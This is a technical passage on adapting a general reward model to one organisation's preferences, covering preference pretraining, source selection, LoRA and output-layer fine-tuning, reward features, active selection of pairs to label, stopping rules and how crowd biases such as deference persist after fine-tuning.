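The preference loss sometimes works on its own. Wang and colleagues used only the Bradley–Terry loss for *WorldPM*, with newer base models, more pairs and larger batches, and pretraining usually helped. Their model relied less on length as training went on, so the second loss may matter most in short runs. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, used the combined loss.

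Anyone copying the setting λ = μ = 1 should check whether the code sums or averages the language-modelling loss over tokens (words or parts of words). For a 200-token answer with an average loss of 2 per token, the language-modelling loss is 400 if the code sums and 2 if it averages. The preference loss starts at about 0.69, so the same weights can produce a very different balance between the two losses.

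The choice of text for the language-modelling loss may also matter. Training on the crowd's preferred answers teaches the model to imitate all of them, including the padded and deferential ones. The organisation could instead apply the loss to its own manuals and past advice. This might keep the features rich without training the model to write like the crowd, though that is a guess worth testing in a small trial.

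Batch size matters less. Wang and colleagues got better results with larger batches, up to 40,000 pairs per training step. But they used 256 steps for every batch size, so the model trained on 10.2 million pairs with the largest batches and only 640,000 with the smallest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that batches of about 10,000 pairs sped up training with little effect on performance.

### Pooling the data or training in sequence

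The organisation could skip the separate first stage and train once on all the data. Meta did something like this for Llama 2. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, reports that Meta trained its reward models on a mixture of its own labels and public datasets, including Stack Exchange. Meta had first used the public data to get the reward models started while it was still collecting its own.

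Pooling works badly on contested pairs unless the target labels get extra weight. On the pressure-test question, 60% of the crowd and 10% of the staff prefer the long, deferential response. With 100 crowd votes and 10 staff labels, 61 of the 110 labels favour the long response, so the pooled model would too. Each staff label must count 2.5 times to produce a tie, and 40 times for the model to give the short response a probability of 80%. On the torque question the two groups agree, so the model gets the order right without extra weight. If all target labels share a single weight, it has to be high enough for the contested pairs, which wastes some of the crowd's information on the others.

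In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem as one reward model having to average incompatible signals. They train several specialised reward models and learn how to combine them for each case, which improved preference prediction in simulated robot-control tasks. The reweighting in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* keeps a single reward model.

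For a principal with 1,000 pairs and millions of general ones, the better default is to train on the general pairs first and the principal's pairs second. The final updates then come only from the principal's labels, not from batches that mix them with the crowd's. The organisation can also reuse the pretrained model when its policy changes, or try several fine-tuning settings without repeating the general pretraining. Pooling the two datasets makes more sense when they are similar in size and mostly agree.

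Combining separately pretrained models seems to add little. Askell and colleagues pretrained one model on Reddit and another on Stack Exchange, fine-tuned both on the same summary judgements and combined their predictions. Accuracy rose by only about half a point.

### Selecting sources with held-out target data

Public benchmarks can narrow the list of sources, but only the principal's own pairs can show which source helps with the principal's preferences. *Multi-Attribute Preferences* (Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi, 2024) presents a way to identify helpful sources for Bradley–Terry models. The target is one kind of judgement about a set of objects, such as overall liking of a food, and the sources are other judgements about the same objects, such as taste or colour.

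The method has three steps:

1. *Select.* Split the target pairs into three parts. Fit one model to two parts and another to the same two parts plus a source, then compare their losses on the third. Repeat for each part and each source. Keep a source if it lowers the average loss, or raises it by no more than a set tolerance.
2. *Pool.* Fit one set of scores to the target pairs and all the selected sources together.
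3. *Correct.* Refit the scores to the target pairs alone, with a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared distance from the pooled scores.

The last step uses the same kind of penalty as the worked example with 100 features. With a small λ, the target pairs determine the scores almost entirely, and with a large λ, the scores stay near the pooled fit. Cross-validation on the target pairs sets λ.

Hermes and colleagues prove an error bound for the case where the useful sources are already known. The bound requires every dataset to contain the same objects and the average preference probabilities across the pooled data to fit a single Bradley–Terry model. The second condition is strong, since averaging two such models doesn't generally give another. The pooled scores must also be close to the target's. More source data reduces the sampling error but not the difference between the pooled and target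 scores.

In simulations with 10 objects and 10 sources, some close to the target and some not, the average errors in the scores were:

| Comparisons per dataset | Useful sources | Sources known | Sources selected | Target only | Everything pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | very close | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1,500 | very close | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 500 | loosely related | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
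| 1,500 | loosely related | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Selection did nearly as well as knowing which sources were suitable. Tripling the data hardly improved the results of pooling all the sources, because it also added data from the unsuitable ones. In the last row, training on the target data alone did slightly better than any transfer.

A permissive selection rule can change a ranking considerably. Hermes and colleagues ranked 13 cassava varieties for making eba, a West African staple, using 1,200 comparisons of overall preference and 1,200 for each of seven other qualities. All seven qualities passed the selection rule. Adding their data to the overall preference data moved the variety Sape from first to seventh and Game Changer from fifth to first. Nobody knows the true ranking, so the added data may have corrected for noise or moved the ranking away from what the tasters wanted.

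The rule can also reject a source that would be informative if its labels were reversed. Hermes and colleagues suggest flipping all of a rejected source's labels and testing it again. This would be a bad idea for most crowd data, because flipping the votes to penalise flattery would also reward wrong torque values.

### A small selection example

A reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so the theorem does not cover it, but the selection step carries over easily. Suppose the organisation sets aside some pairs for a final test and splits 1,000 others into three parts of about 333, of which 67 are contested. It pretrains one model on a sample from each candidate source, fine-tunes each on two parts at a time, and adds up the loss on the third. These numbers are invented averages over the three parts:

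| Preference pretraining | Loss on contested pairs | Loss on other pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 156 | 200 |
| Engineering forum | 43 | 145 | 188 |
| Votes on AI assistants | 60 | 143 | 203 |
| Votes on a companion app | 66 | 149 | 215 |

Hermes and colleagues set the tolerance to the larger of the standard deviation of the three losses without the source and 1% of the number of pairs in a part. If those losses were 196, 200 and 204, the standard deviation would be 4 and 1% of 333 pairs would be 3.3, so the tolerance would be 4. The rule would then keep any source with a total of up to 204, which includes the engineering forum and the assistant votes but not the companion app.

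The organisation should not accept the assistant votes as they are. They help on ordinary pairs but raise the average loss on contested pairs from 0.66 to 0.90, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving both responses the same score. The organisation could remove the pairs whose responses differ in deference and test the rest again, or use the engineering forum alone. A sensible stricter rule is to accept data only if it lowers the total loss and does not clearly raise the loss on contested pairs.

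This takes three pretraining runs and twelve fine-tuning runs. Using samples of 800,000 pairs, as in the forum comparison, would reduce the compute needed, although the best source at that size may not be the best at 15 million. The option that scores best also tends to look better than it is, because chance helped raise its score, so the final test needs pairs that weren't used in the selection.

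### Selecting reward models by the responses they lead to

The organisation wants better advice, and loss on labelled pairs is only a proxy for that. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, start from several existing reward models of unknown quality and judge each by the language model it produces. This measure, policy value, is the average true reward of that language model's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. They prove that, with this penalty, a language model with high policy value tends to produce the kinds of responses the best one would, so people's labels on its responses are informative.

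True reward is hard to measure, so the practical version of the algorithm uses win rates instead. People compare each candidate's responses with those of the model in training. The algorithm tries the candidates in turn, favours those that win most often while still testing those whose win rates are uncertain, and stops borrowing when none beats the model in training.

Huang and colleagues tested this on news summaries with an 80-million-parameter model and a reward model in place of human judges. The sources included two automatic measures of similarity to a reference summary and two larger language models. After three rounds, the resulting model won 54.0% of comparisons against a model trained without borrowing and 53.3% against one that used the worst source throughout. It roughly tied, at 50.6%, with one that used only the best source. By the third round, the method had gone back to ordinary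 learning.

The gains are small, but the design has an advantage for a principal with unusual values. The borrowed reward models only influence which responses the judges see, and the judges still provide every preference label. A crowd's liking for deference could waste some of the staff's labelling time, but it would not enter the training data as a preference. The method chooses one source at a time for all prompts, so it cannot use a source for questions about torque values and ignore it for questions about skipping a pressure test. Huang and colleagues leave choosing a source for each prompt to future work.

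## Fine-tuning the reward model on the principal's preferences

After preference pretraining, the organisation has 1,000 pairs labelled by its own staff and a reward model that predicts the crowd's choices. It must now decide how many of the model's weights to fine-tune. Fine-tuning all of them can remove the preference for deference the model learned from the crowd, but it can also damage the model's ability to spot a wrong torque value. Fine-tuning only a few reduces that risk, but may leave the model unable to represent what the organisation wants.

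### Four ways to adapt the model

Every method below starts from the general model's weights, θ_S, and uses the Bradley–Terry loss summed over the target pairs, written L.

| Method | What training minimises | What it can change in an 8-billion-parameter model | Target pairs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | L over all weights | 8 billion numbers | Many thousands |
| Low-rank updates | L over A and B, with each chosen weight matrix W replaced by W + BA | Usually tens of millions | Hundreds to thousands |
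| New output layer | L + (β/2)\|w\|² over w, with score w · φ and features φ frozen | About 4,000 | Hundreds, or tens if there are few features |
| Penalty for moving | L + (τ/2)\|θ − θ_S\|² over all weights | 8 billion, at a cost | Any number, if τ is well chosen |

The last column is a rough judgement, since no experiment has compared all four methods on one principal's data at each size.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains that low-rank updates, usually called LoRA, rest on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only simple changes to each weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, LoRA instead trains two smaller matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, which together have 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many.

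LoRA usually preserves more of a model's existing capabilities and tendencies than full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), rank-16 updates learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot less, while rank-256 updates learned as much and still forgot less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting even when both methods fitted the new data equally well, though not always. These experiments tested language models on skills, not reward models on values. If the result carries over, LoRA would preserve more of the general reward model's knowledge of correct answers, but also more of its tendency to favor deference.

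A new output layer has far fewer weights, but 4,000 weights are still enough to memorise 1,000 labels. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe, a method that gives each user a weighted mix of shared scoring layers. It reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs but 61% on new ones. Their own method, which penalises large scoring weights, reached 72.5% on training pairs and 67% on new ones.

Penalising movement away from the general model limits the damage when labels are few, but it cannot produce a gain over that model. Eldagla and colleagues penalised each new user's departure from a shared scoring layer. Accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared layer alone when each user had five pairs, and it approached but never exceeded the shared layer's accuracy with up to 50. Ordinary weight decay cannot replace this penalty because it pulls weights towards zero instead of θ_S.

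Xu and colleagues found small gains for real users. On Chatbot Arena, with 12 labelled pairs per new user, an unmodified general reward model predicted 76.9% of choices. Fitting one scoring layer to everyone's labels raised this to 78.1%, and LoRe, which adapts to each user, reached 78.4%. Their method, which also uses the model's confident predictions on unlabelled responses as extra labels, reached 81.0%. Results varied by one to three points between runs, so only the gain from their method is at all convincing.

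### Learning reward features from many raters

Pooled votes don't train a model to separate the qualities on which raters disagree, so its features may be poor material for a new output layer. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train features for this purpose:

1. *Learn shared features.* Collect pairs from many raters and record who labelled each one. Train a network that outputs d numbers, φ(x, y), for response y to prompt x, along with d coefficients w_h for each rater h. The rater's score for the response is w_h · φ(x, y), and training fits the network and all the coefficients together with the Bradley–Terry loss.
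2. *Freeze the network.* From here on, φ does not change.
3. *Fit the principal's coefficients.* Minimise −Σ log σ(w · [φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)]) over w alone. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no misleading local minima.

The method doesn't require anyone to name the features or explain their choices. To test it, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as length or the number of adverbs. With 10 labelled pairs from a new user, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of that user's choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model on the same 10 pairs did no better than leaving it unchanged, so the gain came from keeping each rater's choices separate while learning the features.

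The first step needs general data that records each annotator's choices. PRISM and Community Alignment do this, but Stack Exchange vote totals do not record who voted for what. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training loss and true loss. The bound shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows, but not if that number is fixed, however many pairs each rater labels. A principal buying general labels should therefore prefer 1,000 people labeling 20 pairs each to 20 people labeling 1,000 pairs each.

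The method in *One Adapts to Any* also learns a starting point for the coefficients. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, it beat the unmodified general model by about five points on judgements of summaries but by only 0.3 points on Chatbot Arena.

### A two-feature example

Suppose the shared features are correctness and deference, and the crowd's coefficients are 1 and 0.7. In the pressure-test pair, the short response is 1 unit more correct than the long one because it states the safety rule plainly, but it is 2 units less deferential. The crowd's score for the short response minus its score for the long one is 1 × 1 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.4, so about 60% of voters prefer the long response.

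The staff label 100 pairs of this kind and choose the short response in 90. They also label 100 pairs in which one response is 1 unit more correct and both are equally deferential, and they choose the more correct one in 73. Without a penalty, logistic regression matches both percentages exactly:

w₁ = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.0,

w₁ − 2w₂ = log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2.

So w₁ is 1.0 and w₂ is −0.6. The organisation values correctness as much as the crowd does, but it penalises deference. The new coefficients apply to every topic. If two answers about lubricants are equally correct but one is 1 unit less deferential, the model now gives that one a 65% chance of being preferred, up from 33%.

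The 95% interval for w₂ runs from about −1.0 to −0.2, so 200 labels are enough to determine its sign. With 10 pairs of each kind and similar percentages, the interval would run from about −1.8 to 0.6. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users never made labelling errors, which may be one reason so few pairs were enough.

### Values that no shared feature expresses

Reweighting features cannot teach the model a value that none of them captures. The organisation wants wrong assumptions corrected in the first sentence. Suppose two answers contain the same sentences in a different order, and no feature depends on that order. Then φ is identical for both, the score difference is w · 0 = 0, and the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred whatever the coefficients are, so more labels would not help. The organisation would have to add a feature by hand, which Barreto and colleagues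 suggest for agreed standards such as safety, or let fine-tuning change the network itself.

The coefficients must also be allowed to be negative. LoRe restricts its weights to positive numbers that sum to 1. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated users with opposing tastes, and with one shared feature it scored 51%, no better than guessing. When negative weights were allowed, one feature was enough to score 89%. A principal who penalises what the crowd rewards should check for this restriction before adopting a method.

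A linear score has another limitation: if shorter is better, the shortest answer is always best. The ideal-point model instead scores a response by how close it is to what the user would like most. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, use

score = −|f(x) − f(a)|²,

where x is the response together with its prompt, a is the user's ideal point, and f is a learned map shared by all users. If the organisation's ideal length is 80 words, this model can rank an 80-word answer above both a 20-word one and a 200-word one. A score linear in length cannot. But a learned feature need not be linear in length, so reward features can represent the same preference if one of them peaks in the middle.

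To save labels, Chen and colleagues make each user's ideal point a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, so a new user's pairs only have to determine the weights. With 10 pairs per new user, one version reached 91.6% on summaries, against 55.4% for a model without personalisation. The users in that test differed only in whether they preferred longer or shorter summaries. That version measured similarity between directions instead of distance, so the result isn't evidence for ideal points in particular.

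Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model will not generalise to users who fall outside the range of the prototypes. If the organisation's preference for blunt answers is stronger than any prototype's, the closest match will still be too deferential.

### How much disagreement changes the result

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement. In one, five real annotators judged summaries and mostly agreed. In another, P-SOUPS, simulated users had opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.

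On the summaries, a general reward model with no adaptation was right 65% of the time. Models trained only on an individual's own labels were right 56% of the time with 1,000 pairs and 62% with 35,000. On P-SOUPS, the general model was right 51% of the time, while individual models reached 74% with 1,000 pairs. Training on general preferences therefore helped more than 35,000 individual labels where people agreed, but helped almost not at all where researchers had designed the preferences to conflict.

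A third dataset used eight existing reward models as stand-ins for users. One of them agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. For this user, a model trained on everyone's labels scored 35%, and a model trained on the user's own labels scored 71%. Li and colleagues' method, which gives each user a learned offset from a shared representation, scored 57%. Averaged over all eight users, that method was best, with 84% against 81% for models trained on each user's own labels, so the average score is a poor guide for a principal with unusual values.

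Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured this dependence on other users directly. They simulated 100 users with 20 training pairs each and calculated each user's support rate, the average share of other users who agreed with that user's choices. With one reward model for everyone, a user with a support rate 10 points higher had an accuracy about 7.7 points higher. They called the 15% of users with the least support the minority. A second test used the ChatGPT personas of Cheng and colleagues, with three rare preference types held by 5% of users each. Accuracy in per cent was:

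| Training | Minority, first test | Majority, first test | Minority, personas | Majority, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised model | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Personalised, then fine-tuned on the minority | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

PAFO is meant to help the minority without hurting the majority. It trains a model on everyone's preferences, fine-tunes copies on the preferences of minority groups, and then trains a single model to reproduce the score differences of whichever specialist fits each pair. In the first test, this reduced the effect of a 10-point difference in support from 7.7 to 4.2 points.

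A reward model for a single principal doesn't need to serve the majority, so the third row matters more than the fourth. The third row is this experiment's closest match to target fine-tuning, and its result for the minority was 12 points higher than PAFO's in the first test and 8 points higher in the second. The majority's loss matters to the principal only if some of it comes from standards the principal shares with the majority, such as correctness. All the users were simulated, so gains with real users may be smaller.

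In the first test, fine-tuning on the 300 training pairs the minority supplied in total gained 16 points. But when Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a pooled reward model on 30, 100 or 300 of a new user's pairs, accuracy fell from 74% to between 71% and 73%. They made only one pass over the pairs, which may have been too little training. The pooled model also already served their new users fairly well, and fine-tuning can help more when the starting model is often wrong.

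Adaptation can fail for more complicated models too. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), two methods that combine several specialised reward models got worse after adapting to simulated users on 50 examples. The unadapted general model should therefore always be one of the candidates.

### Choosing which pairs to label

The target pairs must vary on the features where the crowd and the principal differ, because pairs in which both responses are equally deferential cannot correct the crowd's liking for deference. These features must also vary separately from the others. Suppose all the organisation's pairs are like the pressure-test pair, with a blunt, more correct response against a deferential, less correct one. The labels then determine only w₁ − 2w₂ = 2.2. The coefficients (1, −0.6) satisfy this, but so do (2.2, 0), which give no weight to deference, and (0, −1.1), which give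 no weight to correctness and would make the model prefer a blunt wrong answer to a polite right one. The organisation therefore needs some pairs in which the blunt answer is wrong, and others in which both answers are equally correct.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, automate this choice for a model with known features. Let x be the feature difference of a labelled pair and p the predicted chance that the user prefers the first response. They keep a running total of what the labels have covered,

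H = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ + βI,

where I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on the coefficients. The next pair to label is the one with the largest xᵀH⁻¹x, which is a measure of how uncertain its score difference still is. Take the 100 pairs in the example that differ only in correctness, with p = 0.73 and β = 1. A further pair of that kind has a value of 1/20.7, or about 0.05, while a pair that differs by 1 unit in deference alone has a value of 1. The rule picks the second. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to estimate a user's coefficients. In a test with real users, responses selected with the method won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default answers.

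A popular alternative is to label the pairs on which the current model is least sure, with a predicted probability near 50%. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) describes this strategy alongside one that spreads the labels over many kinds of feature difference. Choosing uncertain pairs is risky for a principal who disagrees with most people. If the general model is 90% sure that a flattering answer is better, the strategy will skip that pair, even though the staff's label is most needed there.

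In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a fixed design that spread the labels out did well early but then struggled to improve, because it never used the labels it had collected when choosing what to label next. A method that combined the two strategies did best.

The organisation could start with 400 pairs drawn at random from real questions, so that the training data resemble what the model will score. It could then write 400 more that vary deference and correctness separately, and choose the last 200 from cases where the model is still uncertain or wrong. These proportions are a guess, but the order makes sense because the first labels show where more are needed.

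Both responses must also go through the same formatting. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published LoRe code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so the rejected ones appeared with brackets and quotation marks. The model could pick the preferred response from punctuation alone. Correcting the error reduced held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. A held-out test set cannot reveal such a mistake, because it contains the same formatting difference.

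### Learning rate and stopping

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* reports that LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), LoRA caused the least forgetting of six methods in 9 of 12 settings, but in one of the other three, a high learning rate made it cause the most. Dong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003, and Zhao and colleagues used 0.0005. The organisation could try both of these and 0.0001.

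The number of passes over the data matters as much. Dong and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 passes for sets of 1,000 pairs, reasoning that a small set needs about as many updates as a large one. More passes also give the model more chances to memorise mistakes in the data.

The usual rule is to stop when the average held-out loss stops falling. For an organisation that cares most about contested pairs, this can be too early. The following losses are invented, with 20% of the pairs contested:

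| Passes | Contested pairs | Other pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The average loss is lowest after two passes, when the loss on contested pairs is barely below the 0.69 that comes from guessing. Stopping after four passes lowers the contested loss considerably and raises the loss on other pairs only slightly. After eight, both losses are higher. A sensible rule is to stop when the contested loss is lowest, as long as the loss on other pairs has not risen by more than a limit set in advance.

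In the earlier example, 19 of the 30 apparent disagreements with the general model were probably labelling mistakes. A stopping rule that relied on those pairs would favour the checkpoint that best reproduces the mistakes. Staff should therefore relabel the apparently contested pairs to find out which really are contested before using them in the stopping rule.

### Keeping general competence

Fine-tuning on one set of preferences can damage abilities that the target pairs never test. Dong and colleagues measured this by starting from a general reward model that scored 92% on the safety questions of RewardBench and 84% on its reasoning questions. After fine-tuning on individual users' labels, the scores were:

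| Target data | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 93% | 84% |
| Eight reward models as users | 88% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% |

The P-SOUPS users had preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so the loss of safety was a side effect. It was even larger when Dong and colleagues fine-tuned one model on all the P-SOUPS users at once. Safety fell 22 points to 70%, and reasoning fell to 58%. Those users contradict one another, and the model learned nothing useful from their labels, ending at 49% accuracy on their preferences. Inconsistent labels from an organisation's own staff might do similar damage.

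One remedy is to keep some general pairs in the training data:

L(target pairs) + ρ · L(selected general pairs).

A larger ρ preserves more of the general model's competence but slows the fit to the target. The choice of general preference pairs matters more than the exact weight. Pairs with a clear factual error or a dangerous instruction train the model on standards the organisation shares, while ordinary votes on AI assistants would also train it to reward deference again. Staff can check a few hundred candidate pairs and drop any where they disagree with the recorded preference.

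If no value of ρ keeps the safety score high without raising the loss on contested pairs, the organisation can keep the general model unchanged as a separate check. The fine-tuned model would rank the answers, and the general model would only flag unsafe ones. This doubles the computation needed for scoring, and the staff would have to set the threshold using their own questions, since a general model may also score ordinary advice about pressurised gas as unsafe.

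## What remains of earlier preferences after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned reward model can predict the staff's choices well on held-out pairs and still reward deference on other questions. Fine-tuning changes the model only in ways that improve its fit to the target pairs, so some of the crowd's preferences may remain as a prior. A reward model with two features is enough to show how this happens.

### Weights that the target pairs cannot change

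Suppose the model scores each response with a weighted sum of its features. For a target pair, let x be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, and let p be the probability the model gives to the staff's choice. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss changes the weights by

Δw = η(1 − p)x,

where η is the learning rate. Every update is a multiple of some pair's feature difference, so the total change is always a weighted sum of those differences (in mathematical terms, it lies in their span). If the two responses in every pair are equally deferential, the deference entry of x is always zero and the weight on deference stays exactly where the crowd's votes left it.

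Say the crowd's weights are 1.0 for accuracy and 0.8 for deference. All the target pairs differ only in accuracy, and the staff choose the response that is 1 unit more accurate 88% of the time. Fine-tuning raises the accuracy weight to log(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0, and leaves the deference weight at 0.8. The model then compares two new answers, one of which is 0.3 units more accurate but 1 unit less deferential. The blunter answer's lead is

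2.0 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

It loses, although the organisation dislikes deference and would prefer this answer on both counts.

Fine-tuning helped a little, since the same answer trailed by 0.5 before. But when two answers are equally accurate, the model still gives the more deferential one a 69% chance of being preferred, the same as before fine-tuning. Held-out pairs like the training pairs cannot reveal this problem because they also differ only in accuracy, and the model ranks the more accurate answer first in all of them, both before and after fine-tuning.

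The starting weights also matter when two features always vary together. If the preferred answer in every target pair is 1 unit more accurate and 2 units less deferential, with a lead of 2.2, as in the pressure-test pair, many combinations of weights fit the labels equally well, as explained in the previous section. Gradient descent from the crowd's weights moves along the direction (1, −2) and stops at 1.56 for accuracy and −0.32 for deference. The remaining influence of the crowd's weights is useful here because it keeps the model ranking a polite correct answer above a blunt wrong one.

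Training for longer on the same pairs can make the leftover weight matter less. If the staff always chose the more accurate response, the accuracy weight would keep growing and eventually become much larger than the leftover 0.8 on deference. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for one-token responses, frozen features and labels the model can fit perfectly. Under those conditions, the weights end up pointing in the same direction wherever they started. In the example, though, raising the accuracy weight from 1 to 8 takes roughly 500 times as many updates as raising it from 1 to 2. Deference would also still decide between equally accurate answers, a case the theorem does not cover.

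### From a linear score to a deep network

The last layer of a deep reward model is also a weighted sum, but of thousands of hidden numbers instead of two named features. If only that layer trains, Razin and colleagues show that one update changes the score of an unseen response by approximately

η(1 − p) · h · (h₊ − h₋),

where h is the unseen response's hidden representation and h₊ and h₋ are those of the preferred and rejected responses. The score rises if h is more closely aligned with the preferred response than with the rejected one. When every layer trains, extra terms appear that are hard to interpret.

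An experiment that trained all of the models' weights tested the prediction. Small models learned to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then ranked paraphrases of those responses perfectly. This is encouraging for the organisation, because it means a correction can carry over to answers that share few words with the training pairs. In the same experiment, implicit reward models, which compute the score from the probability a language model gives to the response, ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly. With these models, a correction in one wording could have the opposite effect in another.

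Exact zeros are unlikely in a deep network. In the organisation's pairs, the more accurate response may happen to be slightly less deferential, say by 0.1 units. The deference weight would then fall by 0.1 for every 1.0 that the accuracy weight rises, ending near 0.7, and the blunt answer in the example would still narrowly lose. If the more accurate response happened to be slightly more deferential instead, fine-tuning would make the model favour deference more.

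Changes to earlier layers can have the same effect even without such a correlation. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network with two linear layers. Fine-tuning changes the first layer only in directions that the training inputs span, but it also changes the output layer, which acts on every direction.

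For instance, suppose a single hidden unit computes 1.0 × accuracy + 0.8 × deference, and the output layer multiplies the result by 1. Training on pairs that differ only in accuracy raises the unit's accuracy weight and the output multiplier at the same rate. When their product reaches 2.0, each is about 1.41. The unit's deference weight is still 0.8, but deference now affects the score by 1.41 × 0.8, or about 1.13. The blunt answer trails by 0.53, slightly more than before fine-tuning, even though no target pair involved deference. This would not happen if accuracy and deference had separate hidden units, but it is hard to tell in advance which features share units in a real network.

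Kumar and colleagues also compared fine-tuning methods on ten image datasets. Compared with training only a new output layer, training the whole network raised accuracy by 2 points on images like the training images but lowered it by 7 points on images from elsewhere. Fitting the output layer first and then training everything beat full fine-tuning on both kinds of images. They argue that an untrained output layer forces large changes in the features. A reward model with preference pretraining already has a trained output layer, so fine-tuning may damage its features less. But that layer was trained on the crowd's preferences and may still have to change a lot.

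Some biases in real reward models behave like a weight on a single feature. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A simple linear correction that needed little labelled data reduced some of the biases they studied, but others persisted. The two-feature example is therefore a good guide to only some residual priors.

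### Planted biases in image classifiers

Image classification allows cleaner experiments, because researchers can plant a bias in the source data and keep the target data fixed, but the results are only an analogy for preferences. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start from the same argument about spans. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained a network on the altered collection. They then adapted the network to other tasks whose images contained no squares.

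Adding the square to test images made the adapted networks misclassify images that they had otherwise got right. The effect was weaker when all layers were retrained than when only the last layer was. A small share of marked photographs was enough to cause it. Adding more of them made the original network more sensitive to the square but had no clear effect on the adapted ones. Architectures other than the main one, ResNet-18, seemed more robust when all layers were trained.

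The pattern also appeared with ordinary objects. In one source dataset, people were photographed with dogs but never with cats. Salman and colleagues adapted the network using 485 photographs of each animal, none of which contained people. The adapted network's predictions still depended heavily on whether a person was in the picture, even when all its layers had been trained.

They then put the yellow square on target images at random, so that it no longer predicted anything. Training all the layers now removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it, probably because the frozen features had mixed the square with information the classifier needed. By analogy, an organisation that replaces only the output layer of its reward model might be unable to fully remove a crowd preference, even with well-chosen pairs.

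Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They trained one network to classify faces by gender and others to recognise features such as hats. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs to recognise one of 11 attributes, and compared how often it wrongly detected the attribute in women and in men. The network trained on gender ended up no more biased than the others for seven attributes, but more biased for the remaining four.

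Adding target data removed the difference, which took about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The inherited bias mattered most when the attribute was harder to see than gender and strongly correlated with it in the target data. Changing the composition of the target data also helped. In one case, raising the share of women among the photographs with the attribute from 20% to 30% almost halved the bias while keeping performance high.

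Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the bias about people and dogs persisted when all layers were trained. A more likely reason is that the target photographs of faces included both men and women, so fine-tuning could correct the use of gender, whereas the target photographs of dogs and cats included no people.

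The numbers of photographs cannot be converted into numbers of preference pairs. But they differed eightfold between two attributes of the same faces, which suggests that no single number of pairs will be enough for every preference an organisation wants to correct.

### How long a base model's leanings last

The most detailed measurements for reward models are of leanings that come from the base model. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst. The researchers used psychologists' word lists to identify words about agency, meaning individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships (such as "love" and "family").

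When the question was about the best thing, the ten models split the same way as the pair in the controlled experiment described earlier. The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). They are also relative, because even the Llama models' top ten words included more about communion (3.7 on average) than about agency (2.3). The Gemma models' top ten included an average of five communion words and no agency words. With a second set of word lists, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

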